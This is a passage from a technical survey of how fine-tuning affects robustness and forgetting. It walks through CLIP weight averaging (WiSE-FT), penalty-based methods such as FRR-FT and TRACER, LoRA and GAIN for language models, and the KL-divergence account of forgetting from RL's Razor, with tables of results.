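| Fine-tuned | 81.3% / 3.5% | 88.3% / 22.4% |
| With $\gamma$ from the score gap | 80.3% / 30.5% | 87.7% / 44.9% |
| With $\gamma$ from the split | 60.1% / 54.0% | 82.3% / 63.1% |
| With $\gamma$ chosen on test data | 73.6% / 47.6% | 79.1% / 66.9% |

Most of the loss on absent classes is therefore recoverable, but a poor choice of $\gamma$ hurts accuracy. On a third benchmark, VTAB, the splitting method lowered overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%.

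Varying the calibration factor $\gamma$ trades accuracy on the tuning classes against accuracy on the absent ones. In most cases, the fine-tuned model's trade-off curve is better than those of the original model and an earlier method by Tu and colleagues. Much of the accuracy that the fine-tuned model seems to lose on the absent classes comes from where it falls on this curve without calibration, which favors the tuning classes.

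The improvement shrinks when there are very few tuning classes or when they differ greatly from the absent ones, as dogs do from trucks. It held across settings of stochastic gradient descent, but with Adam and other adaptive optimizers it required a low learning rate.

### Which account explains which loss

Both accounts follow from the same formula for how features change. In a two-layer linear model, one training step on $N$ examples changes the features $z$ of any other input $x$ by

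$$\Delta z=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the gradient for the features of training example $x_i$. If $x$ has nothing in common with the training examples, every product $x_i^\top x$ is zero and its features stay behind, as in the theory of Kumar and colleagues. If $x$ resembles them, its features move with theirs. Mai and colleagues suggest that this is how a model learns a new style for objects it never saw in that style.

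When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on one task and tested it on others, performance tended to drop most on the tasks most similar to the one it was tuned on.

In the ten datasets Kumar and colleagues used, the new domains contain the same classes as the tuning data. No classes are absent, so the seven-point gap cannot come from scores for absent classes being too low by a constant. On Office-Home, feature distortion is a poor explanation, because the features for absent classes improved and LP-FT made the loss larger. In LP-FT, probing on 30 classes trains the head not to predict the other 35, and fine-tuning starts from that head.

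Freezing the last layer doubled the uncalibrated accuracy on absent classes in the experiments of Tu and colleagues. But Mai and colleagues found that it lowered the quality of the absent classes' features on Office-Home from 73.7% to 69.5%. They suggest that when the last layer is frozen, a model can learn to avoid absent classes only by changing its features. If so, freezing the last layer improves the raw output but damages the features in a way that calibration cannot repair.

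In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on breeds of cats and dogs, then tested it on CIFAR-100 by matching images to class names. The original CLIP scored 60.2%, while the fully fine-tuned models averaged 8.5% across four learning rates. Adding a constant to the scores of absent classes cannot repair this loss either. CIFAR-100 contains no cats or dogs, so all its classes are absent from the tuning data, and the constant would shift every score equally without changing any answer. The test cannot show whether the features became useless or only stopped matching the text, but either would be a change in the image encoder.

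The size of this loss depended heavily on the method. Xia also tried LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. At their best learning rates for the breeds, LoRA reached 91.9% accuracy on them and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning reached 91.2% and kept 5.0%. Averaging over learning rates would have hidden this difference, because LoRA reached only 19.1% on the breeds at the lowest rate.

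## Combining the pretrained and the fine-tuned model

After fine-tuning, a developer still has the pretrained model, which often does better outside the target domain. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combine the two by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The combined model is the pretrained model at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha=1$. The method, called WiSE-FT, needs no extra training, and the combined model runs as fast as either original.

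They tested it mainly on CLIP, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five datasets with distribution shifts: ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected in the same way), ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet (objects in various scenes) and ImageNet-A (photographs that an older network misclassified).

### One curve, point by point

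These are the results for a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/16:

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.2 | 76.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.65 | 82.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.8 | 82.5% | 58.9% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

As $\alpha$ increases to 0.4, accuracy rises on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Between 0.4 and 0.65, accuracy rises 2.1 points on ImageNet and falls 2.1 points on the shifted sets. Beyond 0.65, ImageNet accuracy levels off and then falls, while accuracy on the shifted sets keeps falling. A developer choosing $\alpha$ therefore faces a trade-off only between 0.4 and 0.65. The model at $\alpha=0.5$ beats the fine-tuned model by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 9.2 points on the shifted sets.

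The best $\alpha$ is 0.2 to 0.3 for renditions, 0.4 for sketches and 0.7 for ImageNet-V2, the shifted set that most resembles the fine-tuning data.

For a larger version of CLIP, fine-tuning gave 86.2% on ImageNet and 68.6% on the shifted sets, and averaging with $\alpha=0.5$ raised these to 86.8% and 76.9%. In 2021, averaging scored 4 to 6 points higher on the shifted sets than earlier methods. Two learning rates whose ImageNet accuracies were 0.3 points apart could differ by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets, so a developer could not have told from ImageNet alone which was better. Averaging made results less sensitive to such training settings.

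### Why the middle can beat both ends

The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer. The model's scores are then linear in the weights that changed, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Suppose the two models give these scores to two pictures of a lemon:

| Picture | Pretrained: lemon, ball | Fine-tuned: lemon, ball | Average: lemon, ball |
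|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 8, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 4 |
| Photograph | 4, 5 | 9, 4 | 6.5, 4.5 |

Each model misclassifies one of the two pictures, but their average classifies both correctly. This works because the models make different mistakes and each is more confident when it is right. Wortsman and colleagues found both conditions in their data. The fine-tuned model had a larger gap between its top two scores on ImageNet, while the pretrained model had a larger gap under distribution shift. When the two models disagreed, the average matched the pretrained model more often on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2.

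### When averaging weights works

When fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging the weights is no longer the same as averaging the outputs, and weight averaging can fail completely. For example, in the two-weight model $f(x)=vbx$, the weights $(v,b)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give $f(x)=x$, but their average, $(0,0)$, always predicts 0. Averaging the two models' outputs would still give $x$.

Now suppose fine-tuning moves the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(1.2,1.1)$. Averaging the weights gives $1.1\times1.05\,x=1.155x$, and averaging the outputs gives $1.16x$. The results are close because the weights have moved only a little. In general, if the output changes linearly with the weights along the path between the two models, then

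$$f(\theta_\alpha)=f(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_0)=(1-\alpha)f(\theta_0)+\alpha f(\theta_1)$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts typically gives a network no better than an untrained one. But a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version share most of their training history. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, the combined model's accuracy at every $\alpha$ was at least the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. Wortsman and colleagues report this result but leave its explanation open.

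The pretrained model also needs a head for the target task. CLIP can build one from class names. For a model pretrained on JFT-300M, which has about 18,000 classes, 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had to be matched to JFT classes by hand. Where no match exists, linear probing could supply the head, as it does in LP-FT.

Averaging outputs has none of these requirements, but both models must run on every image. Wortsman and colleagues combined the outputs of pretrained CLIP with those of an unrelated network that scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the shifted sets. With a weight of 0.75 on the unrelated network, the combination scored 87.0% and 72.9%. The gain in robustness therefore doesn't depend on shared weights, which only reduce the computation needed.

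### Staying close during training

Other methods keep the model close to its pretrained state while it trains, by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\cdot\text{distance from the pretrained model}$$

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, sort these methods by how they measure the distance:

| Method | What the penalty keeps close |
|---|---|
| L2-SP | The weights |
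| LDIFS | The features of the training images |
| CaRot | The features, compared with a running average of the model itself |
| CAR-FT | The outputs: how well each training image matches descriptions of various contexts |
| Lipsum-FT | The outputs: how well each training image matches random texts |
| FRR-FT, their own method | The whole function from image to prediction |

They argue that what matters is whether the model's predictions change on unfamiliar images, and that distance in weights, features or scores is a poor proxy for this. In the two-weight model with $v=10$ and $b=0.1$, adding 0.1 to $b$ doubles every prediction, while adding 0.1 to $v$ raises every prediction by 1%, yet L2-SP penalizes both changes equally. Similarly, a small change in a feature affects the prediction a lot if the head gives that feature a large weight.

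FRR-FT instead aims to penalize

$$\mathbb E_x\,\lvert f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\rvert^2$$

where $f_0$ is the pretrained model and $x$ ranges over images from unseen domains. Since the developer has no such images, FRR-FT uses randomly distorted copies of the training images. A second penalty makes the model give similar predictions for an image and its distorted copy. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, then the average on shifted sets, for three versions of CLIP.

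| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.3% / 49.8% | 68.3% / 59.4% | 59.8% / 43.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.2% / 45.4% | 81.3% / 54.1% | 76.2% / 41.6% |
| L2-SP | 77.6% / 47.5% | 75.5% / 62.4% | 64.4% / 42.4% |
| LDIFS | 77.3% / 50.1% | 81.4% / 60.5% | 76.4% / 41.7% |
| FRR-FT | 79.0% / 52.2% | 83.3% / 63.0% | 76.9% / 46.3% |

FRR-FT was the only method that beat the pretrained model on the shifted sets for all three versions. These results support the method more than the argument about function space. FRR-FT also relies on a proxy, because it uses distorted photographs to stand in for shifts such as sketches. CAR-FT and Lipsum-FT penalize changes in outputs too, so an important difference is that FRR-FT measures those changes on distorted images. Part of the gain doesn't come from staying close to the pretrained model. The second penalty doesn't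 use that model, yet on its own it raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on the shifted sets from 45.4% to 48.5%.

### TRACER

Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, calculate which parts of the pretrained model each kind of penalty preserves. CLIP's *contrastive* training pulls the features of each image towards those of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch. They simplify the image encoder to a matrix $W$ and freeze the text encoder. If $t_i$ holds the text features for image $i$, and the batch has $n$ pairs, the image's target is

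$$y_i=n\,t_i-\sum_{j=1}^{n}t_j$$

These targets are the columns of the *contrastive target matrix*. With two texts, $t_1=(1,0)$ and $t_2=(0,1)$, the targets are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so each image moves towards its own text and away from the other. The targets stay fixed because the text encoder does, which turns fine-tuning into a regression problem:

$$\min_W\;\tfrac12\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

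This step adds a quadratic term to the simplified contrastive loss, so the results that follow apply to the regression and only approximately to CLIP.

The regression has exact solutions. Suppose a weight is 1 after pretraining, its best value for the new task is 3, and $\lambda=1$. The result then depends on $s$, the sum of the squared tuning inputs in that direction. *Self-distillation* here means penalizing differences from the pretrained model's features on the tuning images.

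| Method | No data ($s=0$) | Little data ($s=0.25$) | Much data ($s=9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| L2-SP | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Self-distillation | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prefer self-distillation because it mixes the pretrained and fine-tuned models in the same proportion in every direction that has data. They describe L2-SP as blending all directions, but by their own formula it leaves directions without data unchanged, as self-distillation does. The frozen text encoder acts as a fixed head, so their theory leaves out the mismatch between head and features that Kumar and colleagues say causes feature distortion.

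With a fixed pretrained model as the "teacher", the weight in the example stays at 2 and never reaches 3. A common remedy is to use an exponential moving average of the model being trained, the "student", as its teacher. The pretrained weights' share of this teacher shrinks quickly. If the teacher keeps 99% of its old value at each step, that share is less than 1% after 500 steps. The teacher then almost equals the student, and the penalty becomes small.

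TRACER's teacher averages the whole course of training with weights proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}$$

where $\tau$ is the fraction of training completed. At the end, the first and last tenths of training each contribute about 20% of the average. The penalty compares the features of student and teacher, as well as how strongly they match the images and texts in a batch with each other. In training on ImageNet, the gap between student and teacher stayed larger than it did with an exponential average.

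Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that the student eventually reaches the task's best solution in the directions covered by data, so the weight in the example reaches 3. Ordinary fine-tuning reaches the same solution, and both methods leave the other directions unchanged. The theory therefore predicts no difference between the methods in the limit, and any advantage has to come from stopping training while the teacher still pulls the student back. The researchers trained for ten passes through ImageNet.

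Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then on the same five shifted sets that Wortsman and colleagues used.

| Version of CLIP | Pretrained | CaRot | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.8% / 42.5% | 76.1% / 42.7% | 76.5% / 42.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% / 58.4% | 83.2% / 62.5% | 82.8% / 64.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.6% / 70.9% | 87.0% / 74.1% | 86.3% / 75.3% |

On the two larger models, TRACER gained more than a point over CaRot on the shifted sets and lost less than a point on ImageNet. On ResNet-50, it was no more robust than CaRot. These comparisons leave out WiSE-FT, whose ViT-B/16 curve reaches 61.4% on the shifted sets at an ImageNet accuracy of 82.6%. TRACER scores 2.7 points higher on the shifted sets at about the same ImageNet accuracy, although the fine-tuning settings differed.

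Rankings of these methods can easily change. For L2-SP on ViT-B/16, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report 82.9% on ImageNet and 57.3% on four of the shifted sets, while Yuan and colleagues report 75.5% and 62.4%. The shifted sets are probably the same, since pretrained CLIP scores almost identically on them in both papers. A stronger penalty in the second experiment would explain the difference. When a method has an adjustable penalty, its results vary with the penalty's strength, so a result at one strength is not enough for a comparison.

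### When the pretrained model is weak

All of these methods are based on the assumption that the pretrained model has robustness worth keeping, but averaging it with the fine-tuned model can help even when the pretrained model is bad at the task. On images from wildlife cameras at new locations, Wortsman and colleagues measured F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 15.5 for pretrained CLIP, 39.9 after fine-tuning and 46.1 for the average of the two at $\alpha=0.5$. On satellite images, the same three models had accuracies of 23.8%, 46.0% and 49.5% in the worst region.

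Yuan and colleagues found the same with penalties. Pretrained ViT-B/16 labelled only 15.2% of images from new cameras correctly, but adding the LDIFS penalty, which keeps features close to the pretrained model's, raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on those images from 64.1% to 74.3%. The pretrained model may have useful features that its text-based head cannot turn into species names. The penalty may also reduce overfitting, which would explain why accuracy on the original cameras rose too, from 69.6% to 80.7%. If the pretrained features are poor, there is less reason to expect a benefit.

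A model can be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another. Tiny changes to an image's pixels, chosen to mislead CLIP, can make it give wrong answers, and preserving CLIP as it is would not make it resistant to such attacks. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tune CLIP on altered images and use penalties on features and outputs to limit the damage to its other abilities.

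When the pretrained model is very strong, moving less than halfway towards the fine-tuned one can give better accuracy on shifted data. BASIC-L, a larger model of the same kind as CLIP, scored 84.1% on the shifted sets before fine-tuning and 76.3% after. Combining the two versions at $\alpha=0.5$ gave 83.4%, still below the pretrained model. The best score, 85.0%, came at $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2.

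### When the unseen data were in the pretraining set

CLIP learned from about 400 million images and captions from the web. This collection is not public, but it very likely contained many drawings and paintings. If so, sketches are a source domain for CLIP, and the accuracy that fine-tuning loses on them is forgetting. Averaging then restores something the model had already learned, which is little evidence of how well averaging would work on hospital scans that never appeared online.

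Wortsman and colleagues did not measure this overlap. Their gains on satellite images and wildlife camera photos suggest that averaging also helps in domains that are rarer on the web, but CLIP may have seen similar pictures. A cleaner test would first remove a domain from the model, as Son and colleagues did to evaluate CLIP-DCA, and then compare fine-tuning with averaging.

### Choosing α without data from other domains

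Wortsman and colleagues also report results for an "optimal" $\alpha$, chosen separately for each column of their tables. With this choice, the larger CLIP model reaches 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on the shifted sets. No single model achieves both, because the first figure requires $\alpha$ of at least 0.6 and the second requires 0.35. Choosing $\alpha$ by accuracy on the shifted sets is also oracle selection. They generally recommend $\alpha=0.5$, which avoids a new choice for each test, although this recommendation rests partly on the same curves.

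A developer could instead choose the $\alpha$ with the highest ImageNet accuracy, taking the smallest if several tie. Their figures show what this would give on the shifted sets:

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha$ chosen on ImageNet | $\alpha$ chosen on the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.3% | 68.6% | 76.9% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
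| ALIGN, similar to CLIP | 74.6% | 75.0% | 78.4% | 76.2% | 78.4% |
| Model pretrained on JFT-300M | 65.3% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| BASIC-L | 84.1% | 76.3% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 85.0% |

Choosing the mixing coefficient on ImageNet alone beats the fine-tuned model in every case, by 1.2 to 7.6 points, and falls 1.3 to 2.2 points short of the oracle. Most of the benefit for the CLIP models therefore doesn't require data from other domains. A fixed coefficient of 0.5 does as well or better on the shifted sets, but it lowers ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points for the JFT-300M model and 2.0 for ALIGN.

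The same question arises for the strength of a training penalty, where each new value requires another training run. TRACER's main ViT-B/16 result corresponds to a strength of about 1. Of the strengths Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tried, 0.2 gave the highest ImageNet accuracy, 83.3%, with 62.7% on the shifted sets. A developer who chose that value would have beaten CaRot's reported 62.5% on the shifted sets by only 0.2 points.

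## Specializing language models without losing their breadth

A general language model can write code, answer chemistry questions and follow instructions, and a company that adapts it to legal contracts usually wants it to keep these abilities. To check whether it does, researchers fine-tune a model on one domain, such as mathematics, and compare its scores on general tests before and after. Three tests recur in the experiments below. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. ARC consists of school science questions.

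The original model could already do these tasks, so a lower score after fine-tuning is forgetting. The effect on unseen domains is harder to measure because, as with CLIP, few domains are certain to be absent from the pretraining data. Forgetting gives indirect evidence of this effect, since a model that has become worse at reading everyday English will probably also do worse on a new kind of English document. But stable general scores don't show that a model will do well on new domains. A model tuned on American medical records could keep its HellaSwag score and still misread records from India.

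### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA, which Xia used on CLIP, is short for *low-rank adaptation*. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W=W_0+\gamma AB$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$. The developer chooses the rank $r$ and the scale $\gamma$, and trains only $A$ and $B$. With $d=k=4096$ and $r=16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. For any input, the added term is a combination of the $r$ columns of $A$, so LoRA can change the layer's output in at most $r$ directions.

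In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested whether this restriction protects general skills. They adapted Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, to Python code and to mathematics. For each domain, they trained on either up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text or roughly 70 to 100 million tokens of questions with answers. They measured target performance with short programming problems for code and grade-school word problems for mathematics. The general score is the average of the three tests above.

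| Training data | Target test, full fine-tuning | Target test, LoRA | General tests, full fine-tuning | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

The target scores are each method's best, and some of the general scores come from other points in training. The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the 50.9%, which is for a rank-64 model. At rank 64, LoRA scored only 41.7% on the programming problems after four passes through the question data, so it had also learned less.

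Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will forget less, so it is more useful to compare models with the same target score. In that comparison, the better method depended on the domain. On code, LoRA did better. With question data, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and forgot less. On mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slight advantage. With raw text, its score on word problems rose far above anything LoRA reached, without extra forgetting. The mathematical web pages also caused the least forgetting of the four datasets. Most of their text is ordinary English, so the model was still being trained on it.

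### Rescaling features instead of adding to them

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, propose multiplying weights instead of adding to them. Their method, GAIN, replaces a weight matrix $W$ by

$$W_{\text{new}}=S\,W$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries all start at 1. Training can strengthen or weaken existing features but cannot create new ones. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, also rescales features inside each layer's feed-forward network. On GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, it trains about 230,000 numbers.

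They attribute forgetting to outputs in directions that the pretrained matrix could not produce, which LoRA can create but positive scaling factors cannot. However, a square matrix of full rank already reaches every direction, so LoRA cannot add new ones either. The small size of the changes may matter more, since GAIN's factors stayed between 0.94 and 1.06 in the main experiment.

That experiment trained GPT-2 Large on eight domains in turn: medical abstracts, Wikipedia, financial text, books, medical exam questions, story passages, film reviews and HellaSwag. It measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The table gives the average change from the original model, first on each domain right after training on it, then on the seven earlier domains after all the training.

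| Method | Learning rate | Domain just learned | Earlier domains at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN | 0.001 | −17.9% | −12.9% |
| GAIN-FFN | 0.003 | −21.9% | −6.7% |
| GAIN-FFN | 0.01 | −22.5% | +13.5% |
| LoRA | 0.0003 | −17.6% | +7% to +10% |
| LoRA | 0.001 | −21.4% | +17.9% |

The paper gives two figures for LoRA at the lower learning rate. For a similar gain on new domains, GAIN-FFN performed much better than LoRA on the earlier ones. But the learning rate alone can reverse the result, because at 0.01 GAIN-FFN also performed worse on the earlier domains than the original model.

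Comparing a model with its original version can also hide forgetting. In a run with ten times as much data, GAIN-FFN's average improvement on the first seven domains fell from 17.2% right after training on each domain to 10.2% at the end. The model still counted as improved, although it had lost two fifths of its gains.

On four larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, LoRA worsened results on earlier domains by 20% to 36%, while GAIN-FFN improved them by 7% to 9%. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.001, which was probably too high for LoRA. In a separate test on one of these models, Mistral-7B, medical training with LoRA at that rate lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 51.3% to 28.6%. At a rate of 0.0003, LoRA raised accuracy to 55.9%, about the same as GAIN's 55.6%, and lost at most 1.5 points on any general test. Part of the gap between the methods on the larger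 models is therefore due to LoRA's poorly chosen learning rate.

Yao and colleagues also measured perplexity on domains the model had not yet trained on, which comes closer to a test of unseen domains. After training on the medical abstracts and Wikipedia, LoRA at 0.001 had raised perplexity by 16% on financial text and 18% on the story passages. The smaller version of GAIN changed perplexity by no more than 4% on any remaining domain, but it learned only about half as much in each domain it trained on. LoRA was not always harmful, since after training on the medical abstracts alone it had lowered perplexity on books by 16%.

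### Protecting the weights that matter

A developer can also keep LoRA and penalize changes to the weights on which older skills depend. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, do this with a *Laplace approximation*, which describes the loss near the pretrained weights by its curvature. Before fine-tuning, they run some general text through the model and record how strongly its loss reacts to each LoRA weight. They then train on

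$$L=L_{\text{target}}+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a LoRA weight, $\theta_i^0$ its starting value, and $F_i$ its importance, the average squared gradient on the general text.

Suppose the new task requires two weights, both starting at 0, to add up to 1, and their importances are 9 and 1. An ordinary penalty, which treats both weights alike, would set each to 0.5, making the weighted sum of squared changes $9\times0.25+0.25=2.5$. The weighted penalty would set them to 0.1 and 0.9, which reduces the sum to 0.9. Both solutions fit the new task equally well, but the second changes the important weight much less.

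They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, which they tuned on grade-school mathematics.

| Method | General tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary penalty, set to favour mathematics | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Weighted penalty, set to favour mathematics | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary penalty, set to favour general tests | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Weighted penalty, set to favour general tests | 64.9% | 24.0% |

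The weighted penalty recovered four points on the general tests and lowered the mathematics score by less than one point. But when Sliwa and colleagues set the penalty's strength to favour mathematics, the ordinary penalty did about as well as the weighted one. Adjusting the penalty for the importance of each weight makes a clear difference only when the penalty is strong.

The main comparison used the same three datasets to compute the importances and to measure forgetting, so the method may look better than it would on other skills. Forgetting still fell on all three datasets when the importances were computed from WinoGrande alone or ARC alone. One batch of examples per dataset worked nearly as well as two, so the developer doesn't need the original pretraining data.

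### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Weight penalties rest on the assumption that forgetting depends on how far the weights move. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, searched for a better predictor of forgetting after noticing a difference between two kinds of fine-tuning. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In *reinforcement learning*, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

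They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The reward in reinforcement learning was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but reduced general ability, most sharply in mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can also kept more of its earlier abilities with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

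The best predictor of forgetting was the *KL divergence* between the base model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on questions $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero if the two models give every answer $y$ the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model stops giving answers that the base model gives. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks.

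### Even and odd digits

Training language models to completion hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test called ParityMNIST. A network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit, which counts as correct if both are even or both are odd. For an image of a 4, then, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different models can therefore be equally accurate, as in language tasks where many wordings are acceptable.

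They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a clothing-recognition task, and then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any drop in accuracy on clothes after fine-tuning counts as forgetting. One supervised version labeled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1. Another randomly labeled each even digit either 0 or 4 and each odd digit either 1 or 5. The reinforcement learning version rewarded any answer of the right parity.

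These invented figures for a picture of a 4 illustrate how two equally accurate models can lie at different distances from the base model:

| Model | Probability of 0 | Each of 2, 4, 6, 8 | Each odd digit | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 16% | 4% | 80% | 0 |
| Spreads its answers | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Nearly always answers 0 | 98% | 0.25% | 0.2% | 99% | 2.97 |

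Across methods and settings, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The two supervised versions had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting but lay on the same curve. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58. The highest value came from a measure that weighted each change by its importance, much as the Laplace penalty does. Such a penalty can still reduce forgetting, but total weight change predicts forgetting poorly.

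The $R^2$ was 0.71 for the language models. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both KL divergence and accuracy. Other influences on forgetting could also weaken the fit.

A correlation alone does not show that a smaller divergence causes less forgetting, so they also changed the labels. For each image, they calculated the distribution of correct answers closest to the base model's answers and drew supervised labels from it. In the table's example, this *oracle* distribution would give each even digit 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training a model on answers from another model that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning itself. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

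### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Reinforcement learning of this kind is *on-policy*, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just generated itself. Suppose we sample answers from the base model and discard the wrong ones. If $C$ is the set of correct answers, the remaining answers follow the distribution $\pi_0(\cdot\mid C)$. For any model $\pi$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid C)\big)-\log\pi_0(C)$$

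The first term on the right is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi_0(\cdot\mid C)$. Filtering the base model's own answers therefore gives the closest model that is always correct. Reinforcement learning repeats small steps of this kind. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, it converges to the closest correct model, but neural networks do not in general meet the proof's conditions. The proof also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the forgetting law, though in ParityMNIST that direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

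The second term is a distance that no method can avoid. It is $-\ln0.8\approx0.22$ if the base model is right 80% of the time, and 4.6 if it is right 1% of the time. Learning a task that the base model can hardly do therefore requires a large change, which causes more forgetting if the forgetting law holds there. Reinforcement learning is also slow on such tasks, because the model rarely generates a correct answer to reward.

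Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attribute this to its use of wrong answers, which the model is trained to make less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two explanations on the chemistry questions and found that the source of the answers was what mattered. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that learned from both correct and wrong answers, but took them from outside sources, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

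Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discusses the result alongside *Retaining by Doing*, whose subtitle gives the same conclusion, that on-policy data mitigate forgetting. It is still unclear why changing a model's behavior on the new task should harm its performance on old ones. *RL's Razor* also did not test the largest models, or reinforcement learning that reuses older answers. Its supervised mathematics and chemistry answers came from other language models, so the gap might differ in size with answers closer to the base model's own.

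### A specialist that kept its general scores

Fine-tuning on a narrow domain need not noticeably lower general scores. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 event types, using 200,000 training headlines labelled by the larger Qwen3-32B. LoRA training on the labels alone improved classification, especially the accuracy of the model's probabilities. Scores for general knowledge, graduate-level science and instruction following stayed close to the original model's.

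This result depends on how the researchers chose the runs. They tried a range of settings and kept a run only if it beat the original model on every test, including the general ones. Five runs passed, four of them with the same low learning rate, 0.00005. The study therefore shows that suitable settings exist, but not that a typical run preserves general skills. Chance also affected which runs passed, because the science test has only 198 questions, and the original model's score on it varied from 48.0% to 56.6% over three attempts.

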